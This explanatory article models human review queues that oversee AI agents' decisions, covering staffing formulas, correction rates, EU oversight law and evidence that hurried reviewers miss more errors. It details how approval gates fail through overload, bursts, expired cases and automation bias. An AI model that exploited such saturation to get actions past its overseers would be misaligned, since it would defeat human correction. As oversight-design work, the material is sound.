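# Designing human review queues for AI oversight under hard time limits

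## What a human review queue is and where it can fail

A human review queue is the set of AI decisions waiting for a person to confirm, change or reverse them. Such queues form wherever AI systems produce decisions faster than people can check them, including in content moderation, insurance claims and medical triage. Increasingly, they also form in the work of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to run commands, send messages or move money. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of such workflows, is based on the observation that AI output takes few resources to produce but must wait for scarce human attention.

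Suppose a company lets an AI agent handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent proposes to pay or refuse each invoice, and an employee has 15 minutes to approve or stop the proposal. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes the usual mechanism, in which the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the answer and resumes accordingly. A preset rule can trigger the pause, such as one covering every payment above a certain sum, or the agent can ask for help when something is unclear. Sending a decision to a person for review before it takes effect is called *escalation*. The *escalation threshold* is the level of estimated risk above which this happens.

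Suppose the agent escalates 24 proposals an hour, the *arrival rate*. If a review takes four minutes, one reviewer finishes 15 an hour, the *service rate*. Two reviewers can handle 30 an hour, so their *utilisation*, the share of their capacity taken up by arriving work, is 80%. With only one reviewer, utilisation is 160%, the backlog grows by nine cases an hour, and within half an hour the wait for a new proposal exceeds the 15-minute *hard time limit*. The *default on expiry* is what happens to a proposal that nobody has looked at by then. Waits also build up below 100% utilisation because cases arrive in bunches, and waiting-time formulas make this exact. *Triage* means sorting the cases so that some get an earlier or more thorough look.

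In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) calls this kind of approval gate the standard safety pattern for agents that take irreversible actions. Turan argues that researchers who evaluate such gates wrongly assume that there is one true answer about which actions are risky and that the human reviewer is perfect and always available.

A gate can fail in two ways. A *miss* occurs when the agent pays a forged invoice, or refuses a valid one, and the decision stands. A *false alarm* occurs when an employee stops a sound payment or spends four minutes on one that didn't need review. Which does more harm depends on the work. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, contrasts two cases in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): a bank that blocks a legitimate transaction annoys a customer, whereas a patient may die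 if a clinic overlooks a breast cancer.

### Approval, appeal and audit

Approval before an action is the only form of review that can prevent the harm altogether. But every escalated case takes up someone's attention and holds up the work, and people give up on approval as the steps multiply. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examines how customers supervise the company's agents. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval of each action by default. New users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them seem to have stopped approving every step and instead watch the agent and step in when needed. That can work with one person and one agent, but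 it is harder to see how it would work for an employee reviewing proposals from many agents.

In an appeal, a person reviews a decision after somebody affected by it objects. Appeals take no reviewer time when nobody complains, but they also miss the errors nobody reports. A supplier whose valid invoice goes unpaid will write in, for example, but a forger whose invoice is paid will not. The queue is therefore *asymmetric*, meaning that errors of one kind reach the reviewers far more often than errors of the other.

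In a random audit, reviewers carefully check a random sample of decisions. This *audit sample* gives an estimate of how often the system is wrong, including in cases that neither approval nor appeal would have brought up. But the EDPS points out that sampling happens after decisions are made, so the harm may already have happened, and that people whose cases aren't sampled get no redress from it.

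Some time limits are set by rules, such as a statute that gives a claimant a fixed period to appeal or a company policy that cancels any request that has waited too long. Others depend on how long an action stays reversible. A manager can extend the 15 minutes in the invoice example to 30 if the limit is company policy. But if it is the time left before the bank sends the money, the company can only review faster or start earlier. Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 actions by agents on its public interface and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A late correction therefore still has some value for most actions, though an action can become harder to undo by the minute as other work comes to depend on it.

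### The correction rate

The EDPS defines effective oversight by its results: human involvement has to have a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. The *correction rate*, the share of all wrong decisions that people put right in time, turns that into a number. It is the product of three chances:

> correction rate = chance that a wrong decision reaches review × chance that the reviewer catches it × chance that the correction comes in time and someone carries it out

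Each chance is conditional on the one before. Suppose the invoice agent makes 20 wrong proposals a day, the escalation rule sends 70% of them to an employee, the employee recognises 80% of those as wrong, and 75% of the resulting stops arrive before the money leaves. The correction rate is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%. The company fixes about eight of the 20 errors, even though no stage looks bad on its own.

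Improving one stage can also worsen the others. If the company lowers its escalation threshold until 90% of the errors reach review, the queue gets longer and the reviewers hurry. If the catch rate then drops to 65% and the share of timely stops to 60%, the correction rate falls to 35%, and the company corrects fewer errors despite reviewing more. Whether real reviewers slip that much is an empirical question, but *Agent-Native Applications* warns that review quality can fall when approval requests become too frequent or too rushed.

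The formula leaves out false alarms. An employee who stops every payment catches every bad one but also blocks all the legitimate ones, so the correction rate needs to be reported with a count of wrongly stopped decisions. The correction rate also differs from the *overturn rate*, the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer reverses. Organisations can calculate the overturn rate directly from their records, but it doesn't measure errors that never reached a reviewer.

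The EDPS mainly discusses mistaken assumptions about human oversight, each with a real case, and many of them fit one of the three factors. One such assumption is that a system will hand over the cases it cannot manage. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may have no mechanism for passing the case on, and one that is confidently wrong gives no signal that the case needs passing on. In 2018, the UK's health regulator raised concerns that Babylon Health's symptom checker, in use with a British National Health Service practice, failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks. A user it falsely reassured had no obvious reason to see a doctor.

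A review queue also assumes that reviewers will catch the AI's errors. In one study that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. Explanations do not reliably prevent it. Among 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations that came with simple, readable explanations also lowered accuracy. A manager who estimates the catch rate from how well people do the task unaided will therefore overestimate it. A high rate of agreement between reviewer and machine doesn't show whether reviewers are missing errors. Spanish police followed a domestic-violence risk tool in 95% of cases, which is alarming if the tool was often wrong but not if it was nearly always right.

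The last factor fails when a reviewer sees the error but the outcome doesn't change, or changes too late. Advisers in Poland's employment service had the formal power to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. If police arrest and search someone based on a system's output, then release the person after a human check, the check has caught the error too late to prevent the harm.

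The EDPS also objects to treating review as a safety net for defective systems, and the company's error figures support the objection. If reviewers correct 42% of the agent's 20 daily errors, between 11 and 12 remain uncorrected. Halving the agent's error rate would halve that number. To get the same result from review alone, the company would have to raise its correction rate to 71%.

### What the law requires

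Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. "High-risk" is a legal category that includes certain sensitive uses and certain regulated products. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, override or reverse it, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

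Article 14 mostly concerns the reviewer's ability to catch an error and power to act on it. It sets no minimum review time or staffing level. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI agents, interprets the word "effective" more strictly, as requiring operators to be available when escalations arrive, which makes human oversight a measurable property of the queue. This is an engineering interpretation that doesn't bind regulators, but it is hard to see how oversight could be effective if the reviewer gets to the case after the time limit.

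The obligation does not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

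Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, currently gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. This works as an appeal, so a human reviews the decision only if someone asks. The Commission has proposed changing the article as part of a separate reform. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop that change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October, and White's *EU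 member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that negotiations with the other EU institutions come next. The 2016 wording remains in force until those negotiations finish.

### What public agencies can teach, and where the comparison breaks

Human review was overloaded long before AI. Gelbach and Marcus (2018), in *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, describe American agencies whose caseloads leave judges minimal time per case. In 2013 the average judge hearing disability claims decided nearly 540 cases, more than two per working day. Sixty-one judges decided 41,910 veterans' cases, and the average immigration judge resolved matters for more than 1,000 people. These systems resemble an AI review queue in the ways that matter for design: reviewers are scarce, filing deadlines are strict, and outcomes are contested. Because outcomes are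 contested, a second body often decides the same case again and leaves a record of where the first went wrong.

Federal courts reviewed about 3% of the disability judges' decisions. Assuming one decision in ten was wrong, the courts could have corrected at most 30% of the errors, even if every appeal concerned a wrong decision. The Board of Veterans' Appeals used an audit instead, picking draft decisions at random for a select group of attorneys to correct. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, used data on more than 500,000 of the Board's cases and found that those the attorneys checked fared no better afterwards than those they did not. Because the selection was random, this is unusually strong evidence that an agency can staff a review stage with skilled people and get no measurable improvement from it.

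The comparison is weaker in three respects. The first is that AI errors cluster more, because every copy of a model can make the same mistake, while judges' mistakes vary from person to person. Britain's exam regulator, Ofqual, used a single algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax records against welfare recipients' reported income and sent out debt notices based on the discrepancies for years, while staff under pressure to issue notices often passed them without proper review. Agencies can make clustered errors too, and Gelbach and Marcus give the example of official guidance that distorts many judges' rulings at once, but with AI such errors are the normal case. Clustering can make errors either harder or easier to catch. A reviewer with the same blind spot as the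 model will miss the whole batch, but a flaw that affects 40% of cases will appear in a random sample of ten more than 99% of the time, and one repair fixes all of them. A flaw that affects one case in 10,000 will usually get past both the reviewer and the sample.

AI agents can also overload a review queue faster than people can, because a company can multiply its agents' output by starting more copies. The office that hears Medicare appeals issued 79,377 decisions in 2013 and received 384,151 new filings, almost five times as many, but those filings arrived over a year. If the invoice agent's escalations rose from 24 an hour to 240, the two reviewers would receive 60 proposals in the first 15 minutes and clear seven or eight. Agencies' experience with hiring and overtime is little help when a backlog forms in minutes. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list oversight that "saturates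 faster than humans can intervene" among the failures they examine in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*.

The third weakness is that there may be nobody to appeal a wrong decision. A person whose disability claim is denied receives a decision and can appeal it. But people affected by an automated decision may not know that a system made it, as the EDPS notes, and many of an agent's actions, such as deleting a backup or writing a faulty line of code, are not decisions about a person who could appeal. Errors in those actions have to be caught during approval beforehand, or by monitoring and audits before the damage becomes permanent.

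## How many reviewers a time limit requires

Suppose the company with the invoice agent has grown. Its agents now escalate 60 proposals an hour, a review takes six minutes on average, and someone has to open each case within 15 minutes of its arrival. One reviewer finishes ten cases an hour, so six reviewers have just enough capacity for the average load, but they would still fall further and further behind. No cases arrive in some minutes and four arrive in others, and reviewers can't use a quiet minute to work on cases that haven't arrived yet.

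The place to start is *Little's law*, a basic result of queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines:

> average number of cases = arrival rate × average time each case spends there

By Little's law, the average number of cases in a system equals the arrival rate times the average time each case spends there. The system can be the waiting line, the reviewers' desks or both. The law holds for any order of review and any pattern of arrivals, as long as the backlog doesn't keep growing. If 60 cases arrive an hour and each takes a tenth of an hour to review, an average of six are under review at once, so six reviewers are the bare minimum. If an average of 15 cases are waiting, the average wait is 15 minutes. A manager can therefore estimate the average wait without timing cases, by counting the backlog at random moments and dividing the average count by the arrival rate. But meeting a hard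 time limit depends on the slowest cases, and many can be late even when the average wait is within the limit.

### Why waits rise steeply near full capacity

A team clears a backlog only as fast as its spare capacity allows. Seven reviewers finish 70 cases an hour when all of them are busy. If 60 cases arrive each hour, they have room for ten more, so a burst of ten extra cases takes about an hour to clear. Eight reviewers would clear it in half an hour. If arrivals rise by 10%, to 66 an hour, the spare capacity of seven reviewers falls by 60%, to four cases an hour. The same burst then takes two and a half hours to clear, and other bursts arrive in the meantime.

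For a single reviewer, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ (rho) is utilisation. That ratio is 1 at 50% utilisation, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90%, 19 at 95% and 39 at 97.5%. Cutting the reviewer's idle time from 5% to 2.5% therefore roughly doubles the average wait.

Larger teams can run closer to full capacity because their reviewers are less likely to all be busy at once. If one reviewer works alone at 86% utilisation and each review takes six minutes, cases would wait 36 minutes on average. With seven reviewers sharing one queue at the same utilisation, they would wait less than four. A shared queue is therefore much faster than separate inboxes, unless the cases need different expertise.

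### The chance of missing the limit

The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out the formula for several servers sharing one queue in the early twentieth century, to plan telephone exchanges. It gives the chance that a case waits longer than a time t:

> P(W > t) = C · exp(−(cμ − λ)t)

W is the time a case waits before its review begins, c is the number of reviewers, μ (mu) is the service rate of each one, and λ (lambda) is the arrival rate. The difference cμ − λ is the spare capacity from the last section, and exp is the exponential function. C, the *Erlang C* probability, is the chance that a new case finds every reviewer busy and has to wait at all:

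> C = X / (S + X)
>
> X = (aᶜ / c!) × 1/(1 − ρ)
>
> S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!

Here a = λ/μ is the average number of busy reviewers, ρ is a/c, and c! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to c.

With 60 arrivals an hour and seven reviewers, a is 6, X is 388.8 and S is 244.6, so C is 0.614. The spare capacity is ten cases an hour and the limit is a quarter of an hour, so the exponential term is exp(−2.5), or 0.082. Multiplying C by this term gives 0.050, so about 5% of cases start late.

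| Arrivals per hour | Reviewers | Utilisation | Chance of any wait | Average wait | Started after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7 | 86% | 61% | 3.7 min | 5.0% |
| 60 | 8 | 75% | 36% | 1.1 min | 0.24% |
| 66 | 7 | 94% | 83% | 12.5 min | 31% |
| 66 | 8 | 83% | 51% | 2.2 min | 1.6% |

Over an eight-hour day with 480 cases, a team of seven reviewers starts about 24 cases too late, and a team of eight starts about one too late. On the team of eight, each reviewer is idle for a quarter of the day, and that idle time keeps the queue within its limit. It also protects against a forecast that is too low. If arrivals are 10% higher than planned, the team of seven starts about 160 of the day's 528 cases late, while the team of eight starts about 8 late.

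A company also has to specify what must happen before the limit. If the reviewer has to reach a decision within 15 minutes, a case that needs six minutes of work has to reach a reviewer within nine. With seven reviewers, 14% of such cases wait longer than that, and with eight, just under 2% do.

### Expired cases and bursts

Erlang's formula applies when cases arrive independently, reviewers are interchangeable and take the oldest case first, and review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that every case stays in the queue until a reviewer takes it, however late.

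Once a case passes a hard time limit, its outcome is settled and reviewing it makes little sense. If the software removes each case as it expires and applies the default, reviewers can spend that time on the cases behind it. With seven reviewers and 66 arrivals an hour, about 2.5% of cases expire unreviewed under this rule, whereas 31% start late if expired cases stay in the queue. With 60 arrivals an hour, the figures are 0.75% and 5%.

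However, removing expired cases hides overload, because the queue never grows without limit, even at a utilisation above 100%. Suppose 84 cases arrive an hour. Seven reviewers can finish at most 70, so at least one case in six expires, yet no case on the reviewers' screens has waited longer than 15 minutes. The backlog and the average wait both look acceptable, and only a count of expired cases reveals the problem. An expired case also rejoins the queue if the default is refusal and the agent proposes the same payment again.

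Bursts, by contrast, make the formula too optimistic. Suppose the invoice agents all run at the top of the hour and send their 60 proposals together. Seven reviewers who take exactly six minutes per case start seven cases at once, seven more after six minutes and another seven after 12. The other 39 cases, or 65%, miss the limit. Hourly arrivals and utilisation are the same as in the first row of the table, and the reviewers finish all 60 cases before the next hour's batch. To start all 60 in time, the company would need 20 reviewers, who would have nothing to do for most of the hour, so spreading out the agents' runs is much cheaper.

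Not every organisation can do that, because the burst may come from outside. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on limiting the work that enters human review, cites the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A patent office can spread a surge like that over several years by making applicants wait longer, which a queue with a 15-minute limit can't do.

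### Uneven review times and rework

Waits also depend on how much review times vary. For one reviewer and independent arrivals, the *Pollaczek–Khinchine formula* gives the average wait for any distribution of review times:

> average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × average review time

The new term, v, measures how uneven the review times are. It is their variance divided by the square of their average, so it is 0 when every review takes equally long and 1 when review times follow an exponential distribution. For one reviewer at 80% utilisation whose reviews average six minutes, the average wait is 12 minutes if every review takes exactly six minutes. If nine in ten reviews take three minutes and one in ten takes 33, the average review is still six minutes, but v is 2.25 and the average wait rises to 39 minutes because each long review delays all the cases queued behind it.

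Irregular arrivals have a similar effect. John Kingman's approximation replaces the 1 in (1 + v) with a measure of how uneven the gaps between arrivals are. This measure is 1 for independent arrivals and higher for bursty ones.

*Queue & AI* applies the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula to a choice many organisations now face, between having people do a task themselves and having them review an AI draft. A draft saves time on most tasks. But some errors slip past the reviewer and come back as *rework*, and correcting them can take longer than doing the task by hand. The average task gets shorter and the times get more uneven. If both arrangements can keep up with the work, AI shortens the average wait only if

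> (1 + v_A)/(1 + v_H) < (τ_H/τ_A)² × (1 − ρ_A)/(1 − ρ_H)

The subscript H marks work done by people alone, and A marks work on AI drafts. τ (tau) is the average human time per task, including later rework. The left side is how much more uneven the AI-assisted work is. The right side is how much extra unevenness the queue can handle, which increases with the time AI saves and with how busy the team was before.

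In the paper's main example, a task done by hand takes about an hour, with little variation (v_H is 0.10). With AI, the reviewer spends half an hour on each draft, and in 15% of tasks an error gets through that later adds an average of two hours and 20 minutes of work. The average human time per task falls 15%, from 60 minutes to 51, but v_A is 1.25. The left side of the condition is then 2.05. If one task arrives every two hours, the right side is 1.59, so the condition fails, and AI raises the average wait from 33 to 42 minutes even though it shortens the average task. AI reduces the average wait once arrivals exceed about 0.76 tasks an hour. At 0.9 an hour, the team working by hand is close to overload, and AI cuts the average wait from about five hours to about three.

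The model counts the review and the later rework as one uninterrupted job, which exaggerates the effect. If the rework came back later as a separate case, the same figures would give an average wait of about 33 minutes, almost exactly the wait without AI, although 15% of tasks would wait twice. *Queue & AI* also contains no measurements of real reviewers. Its more robust finding is that AI relieves an overloaded team only if review time plus expected rework is less than the time the task takes by hand, and only if enough tasks go through the AI. With the example's figures, a team that receives 1.1 tasks an hour and can do one an hour by hand has to send at least 61% of them through the AI to keep up. Above about 1.18 tasks an hour, the team can't keep up even if it sends every task through the AI.

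A company can check this only if it counts the rework. If the invoice agent's errors end up with the accounts department or angry suppliers, the review team's own figures will show short reviews and no rework. The unevenness is even harder to measure than the average, because it depends on rare, very long cases that may take months to come back.

Rework increases the number of reviewers needed, even when it takes no longer than a first review. Suppose one review in ten is incomplete and returns to the same queue, and one in ten of those repeat reviews is incomplete too. Sixty new cases an hour then require 60/0.9, or about 67, reviews an hour. Seven reviewers looked adequate, but at this load they would do worse than in the row of the table where 31% of cases start late.

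### Rework in veterans' appeals

American veterans who disagree with a decision on their benefits can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals. If the Board finds that the benefits office did not do enough to help the veteran obtain evidence, it *remands* the claim, sending it back so the office can get that evidence (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *H.R. 3835*). In fiscal 2025 the Board remanded 39% of appeals at least in part, according to Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) figures tabulated in *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* (Hennings, 2026). It remanded 29% outright, and in another 10% it granted part of the claim and remanded the rest. The share remanded at least in part ranged from 37% for veterans who chose a hearing to 41% for those who submitted new evidence without one.

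If every remanded case came back to the Board and the Board again sent back 39%, 100 new appeals would produce about 164 decisions. The true figure is lower, but nobody outside the department can work it out. Under the rules in force since 2019, a remand ends the Board's involvement and the case continues as a "supplemental claim". A veteran who is still dissatisfied has to file a new appeal. The department counts such cases together with ordinary supplemental claims, which rose from 50,102 in fiscal 2019 to 685,669 in fiscal 2025. Hennings, a former judge at the Board whose law firm represents veterans, therefore can't tell how much of that growth is rework. Much of the growth followed a 2022 law that extended benefits to veterans exposed to toxic substances. An AI review queue can easily avoid this problem by giving a returning case its original number. The U.S. House of Representatives'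 *H.R. 6698* (2025), a bill introduced last December, would make the Board identify the causes of remands in its annual report.

Splitting a case into several steps can also make the wait look shorter than it is. A veteran can request a "higher-level review", in which a more senior official looks at a decision again. If that official finds that the office failed to gather evidence, the department opens a supplemental claim to correct the error. Each step has its own 125-day target. In fiscal 2021, veterans who went through both steps waited 196 days on average, according to the department's inspector general (VA OIG) in *VA Developed Reporting Metrics for Appeals Modernization Act Decision Reviews* (2023). Two steps of 98 days would each meet the target, even though the veteran would have waited more than six months in total. A hard time limit should run from when the case first arrives until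 it is finally settled.

Some rework leaves the outcome unchanged. Between fiscal 2020 and 2022, the court above the Board returned about 80% of the decisions it reviewed, mostly because it found the Board's reasoning inadequate. Hennings cites research by Ridgway and Ames, which found that the Board often reached the same result again with better-written reasons. Better reasons have some value to the veteran and to the next court, but a return takes as much of the Board's time whether or not the outcome changes.

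Pressure to finish cases can add to the problem. NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes*, an investigation by a Washington news outlet, reported that the number of claims older than 125 days fell from more than 400,000 in March 2024 to around 70,000, while pending higher-level reviews doubled after President Trump took office. More decisions naturally bring more requests for review, so the doubling doesn't prove that decisions got worse, and in the department's own random sample the share of error-free claims rose from about 79% to 83%. But the inspector general's office told the outlet that its own audits find more errors than the department's do. One attorney at the Board also said that, to save time and meet their quotas, attorneys send a case back as soon as they find one mistake and leave any others for the next round, so the same case may have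 to come back twice.

### Matching staff to the limit

Under the staffing rule in *SARC*, the average wait for a reviewer must be shorter than the time in which the action can be undone without the cost growing. In Erlang's notation the average wait is C/(cμ − λ), where C is the probability that a case has to wait, c is the number of reviewers, μ is the rate at which each reviewer handles cases and λ is the rate at which cases arrive. In the paper's worked example, a company's purchasing agent needs approval for any order of €50,000 or more, and the system refuses any order still waiting after ten minutes. If the expected wait is longer than that, the company has to add reviewers, escalate earlier, block that kind of action or accept that the system will refuse orders nobody has looked at. Escalating earlier helps only if the same cases reach the queue sooner, without more cases being added.

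Whoever sets the escalation threshold needs to know how many reviewers are on duty, because a small increase in escalations can cause many more to be handled late. If a safety team lowers the threshold and escalations rise from 60 to 66 an hour, the share that seven reviewers handle late rises from 5% to 31%.

The test is too weak for a hard limit because it uses the average wait. With 66 arrivals an hour and seven reviewers, the average wait is 12.5 minutes, which passes a 15-minute test even though nearly a third of cases start late. A safer rule is to choose the share of late cases the organisation can tolerate and find the smallest team that stays within it. To start at most 1% of cases late, the running example needs eight reviewers at 60 arrivals an hour and nine at 66. With *SARC*'s ten-minute window and 60 arrivals an hour, eight reviewers would start 1.3% of cases late, so the company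 would again need nine. Bursts and rework would raise the number further, and recorded arrival times are a better guide than any formula to how much.

### Limiting what enters

If an organisation can't add enough reviewers, it can limit the work it admits. Naito proposes capping the hours reviewers spend on review in each period, for example at 100 hours a week for a team of examiners. The organisation uses its own records to set the cap somewhat below the workload at which errors start to rise. Unfinished cases carry over to the next period, and if a case takes longer than expected, the team finishes fewer cases that week.

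Capping reviewers' hours protects the reviewers, but cases can still miss the time limit. If the organisation admits 110 hours of work a week and reviewers do 100, the backlog grows by ten hours every week. After ten weeks it reaches 100 hours, and by Little's law a new case waits about a week. To keep the backlog bounded, the organisation also has to restrict what enters the queue. Naito's proposals include a limit on the number of submissions per person and an extra waiting period for anyone who exceeds it or submits something unusually long.

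Naito also shows that hiring alone only delays overload when work grows by a steady percentage. If work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate nearly doubles the time left before overload. The number of AI agents can grow much faster than the number of patent applications. If a company's escalations grow by 10% a month, doubling its review team delays overload by a little over seven months. These figures are calculated from assumed growth rates, and nobody has tried the full design in a real institution.

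Naito's argument is about institutions such as patent offices and courts, where anyone may submit work and the volume can't be controlled. A company that runs its own agents can tell them to stop, so its cap can simply be a limit on the length of the queue. With seven reviewers in the running example, a case that arrives behind ten others has about a 4% chance of starting late, and one behind 16 has about a 42% chance. The company could have its agents hold new proposals whenever more than ten are waiting. This works if the 15 minutes begin when the agent submits the proposal. If the deadline comes from outside, such as a payment due at noon, holding the proposal only moves the wait to where the reviewers can't see it.

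*When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) models a workflow with admission limits of this kind at each stage. AI workers produce outputs, a second AI system screens some of them, and people approve whatever is released. The screening AI sends rejected outputs back to the AI workers, so human reviewers see less bad work. But it also rejects some good outputs, and redoing those takes capacity the AI workers could have used for new tasks. Screening as much as possible works best in the model when human reviewers are the bottleneck, but less screening is better when the AI workers are, even if the screening system then sits partly idle. The model is designed to maximise the number of tasks finished over the long run, so a company with a hard time limit would still have to check how many cases reach a reviewer late.

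## How time per case changes the errors reviewers make

The staffing figures above assume each review takes six minutes. In practice, reviewers can clear a backlog by spending less time on each case, but they then let more errors through. The increase depends on how sharply accuracy falls as review time shrinks. The best field evidence comes from the US Patent Office, which for decades has cut its examiners' time per case in predictable steps.

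### Patent examiners with less time

A patent examiner decides, among other things, whether an invention is new and not obvious. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, including searching earlier patents and publications, writing up reasons for rejection and answering the applicant's arguments. The patent office sets the hours by technical field and pay grade. In artificial intelligence, an examiner at grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours per application and one at GS-14 gets 23.4. Each promotion between those grades cuts the allowance by roughly 10 to 15%.

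Frakes and Wasserman used these promotions as a natural experiment in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2014). They compared each examiner's decisions before and after each promotion, using 1.4 million applications handled by about 9,000 examiners, so differences in leniency between examiners don't distort the results. Supervisors also assign applications more or less at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners don't start receiving better inventions.

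Patent examiners' grant rates rose with every promotion. Between GS-7 and GS-14, as the time per application halved, the same examiner's grant rate rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. The average grant rate across the office was 68%. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office would issue 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time per application as those at GS-7.

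Examiners also searched less. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner usually has to combine several earlier documents, which takes longer than rejecting it on other grounds. Between GS-7 and GS-14, the share of rejections that were for obviousness fell by about four percentage points, as did the share of cited earlier work that the examiner, rather than the applicant, had found.

Examiners with plenty of time might have been rejecting good applications, so Frakes and Wasserman checked whether owners thought the extra patents were worth renewing. Owners were 22 percentage points less likely to renew a patent after four years if it was issued by a GS-14 examiner rather than a GS-7 examiner, and 42 points less likely after eight. This suggests that the extra patents were weak, but they can't explain the whole eight-year gap. Even on the highest estimate, they are only about a quarter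 of the patents a GS-14 examiner grants, so if all of them had lapsed, the renewal rate would have fallen by about 26 points at most. Either hurried examination also weakens patents that the examiner would have granted anyway, or something else was lowering renewals.

Besides changing an examiner's hours, a promotion comes with more experience and higher pay, but neither seems to explain the rise in grants. Examiners also gain experience and get raises within a grade, where the grant rate eventually fell. By the ninth year at GS-14, it was about seven percentage points lower than on arrival. Weaker supervision is harder to rule out. In the last two promotions, examiners gain the authority to sign decisions themselves, so they may have become less careful. But grants also rose at earlier promotions, where formal supervision stayed the same, and the most time-consuming type of rejection fell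 the most. Supervisors may still informally check examiners' work less closely as they rise, and Frakes and Wasserman concede that their data can't rule this out.

*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020) examines the same question for drug patents, with a better measure of error. Drug companies usually file the same invention with the European Patent Office, which applies similar legal standards but spends more on each examination. If the European office rejects an invention that the American office accepted, the American grant was more likely a mistake. The study separates patents on a drug's active ingredient from "secondary" patents on features such as how a patient takes it. In the year after an American examiner's promotion, the share of that examiner's secondary patents that Europe also allowed fell by 9.7 percentage points, from nearly 90%. For active-ingredient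 patents, which are easier to search, the share fell by 2.3 points, which could be due to chance.

The timing of the drop in European agreement supports the explanation that examiners were short of time. Agreement held steady before the promotion and fell right after it. The drop was smaller when the American examiner could have read a European search report first. The strongest evidence against the supervision objection is that European agreement on secondary patents rose after February 2010, when the American patent office gave every examiner two extra hours per application without promoting anyone.

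Agreement also recovered within about a year of a promotion, although the hours did not. Examiners may have learned to work faster, or they may have worked more carefully to win the promotion and relaxed for a while afterwards. If they learned to work faster, a company that shortens its reviews should expect the most errors at the start, and a trial of a few weeks would overstate the long-term harm.

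The examiners erred towards granting patents because the law presumes that an application is valid. An examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to reject it must grant the patent. If applicants had to prove that they deserved a patent, the same shortage of time would probably produce wrongful refusals. An AI review queue has a similar bias towards whichever answer takes less work. Hurried employees will let forged invoices through if they can approve with one click but must justify stopping an invoice in writing, and they will block valid ones if they must match every invoice to an order before approving it. A company can therefore choose which error it would rather have. The size of the effect may not carry over from a 19-hour examination to a six-minute review, or to other kinds of pressure such as drug-approval deadlines and judges' case quotas.

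### Checking AI advice in a hurry

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested people who, unlike the patent examiners in these studies, had a machine's recommendation to check. The 316 participants, recruited online, solved logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a sick alien based on its symptoms and a set of rules. Some worked against countdown timers and others did not. Some saw the AI's recommendation straight away, and others had to give their own answer first.

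| | Seconds per puzzle, untimed → timed | Correct answers | Wrong AI advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% | – |
| AI advice first | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |

Time pressure made people who saw the AI's advice first much more likely to follow wrong advice, but it barely reduced their overall accuracy. Following the AI is quick and gives the right answer whenever the AI is right. A manager who tracks only the share of correct decisions would therefore hardly notice the change, even though reviewers are there to catch the AI's mistakes. Asking people for their own answer first kept over-reliance lower, but under time pressure it made each puzzle take about a third longer, which is a large increase for a queue near capacity.

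An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, found no significant rise in over-reliance. Participants alternated between timed and untimed blocks, and after a timed block they kept working at the faster pace when the limit was removed. If reviewers do the same, a busy morning could affect their decisions in the afternoon, after the backlog has gone. But the participants were solving unfamiliar puzzles for a few dollars, and professionals might behave differently.

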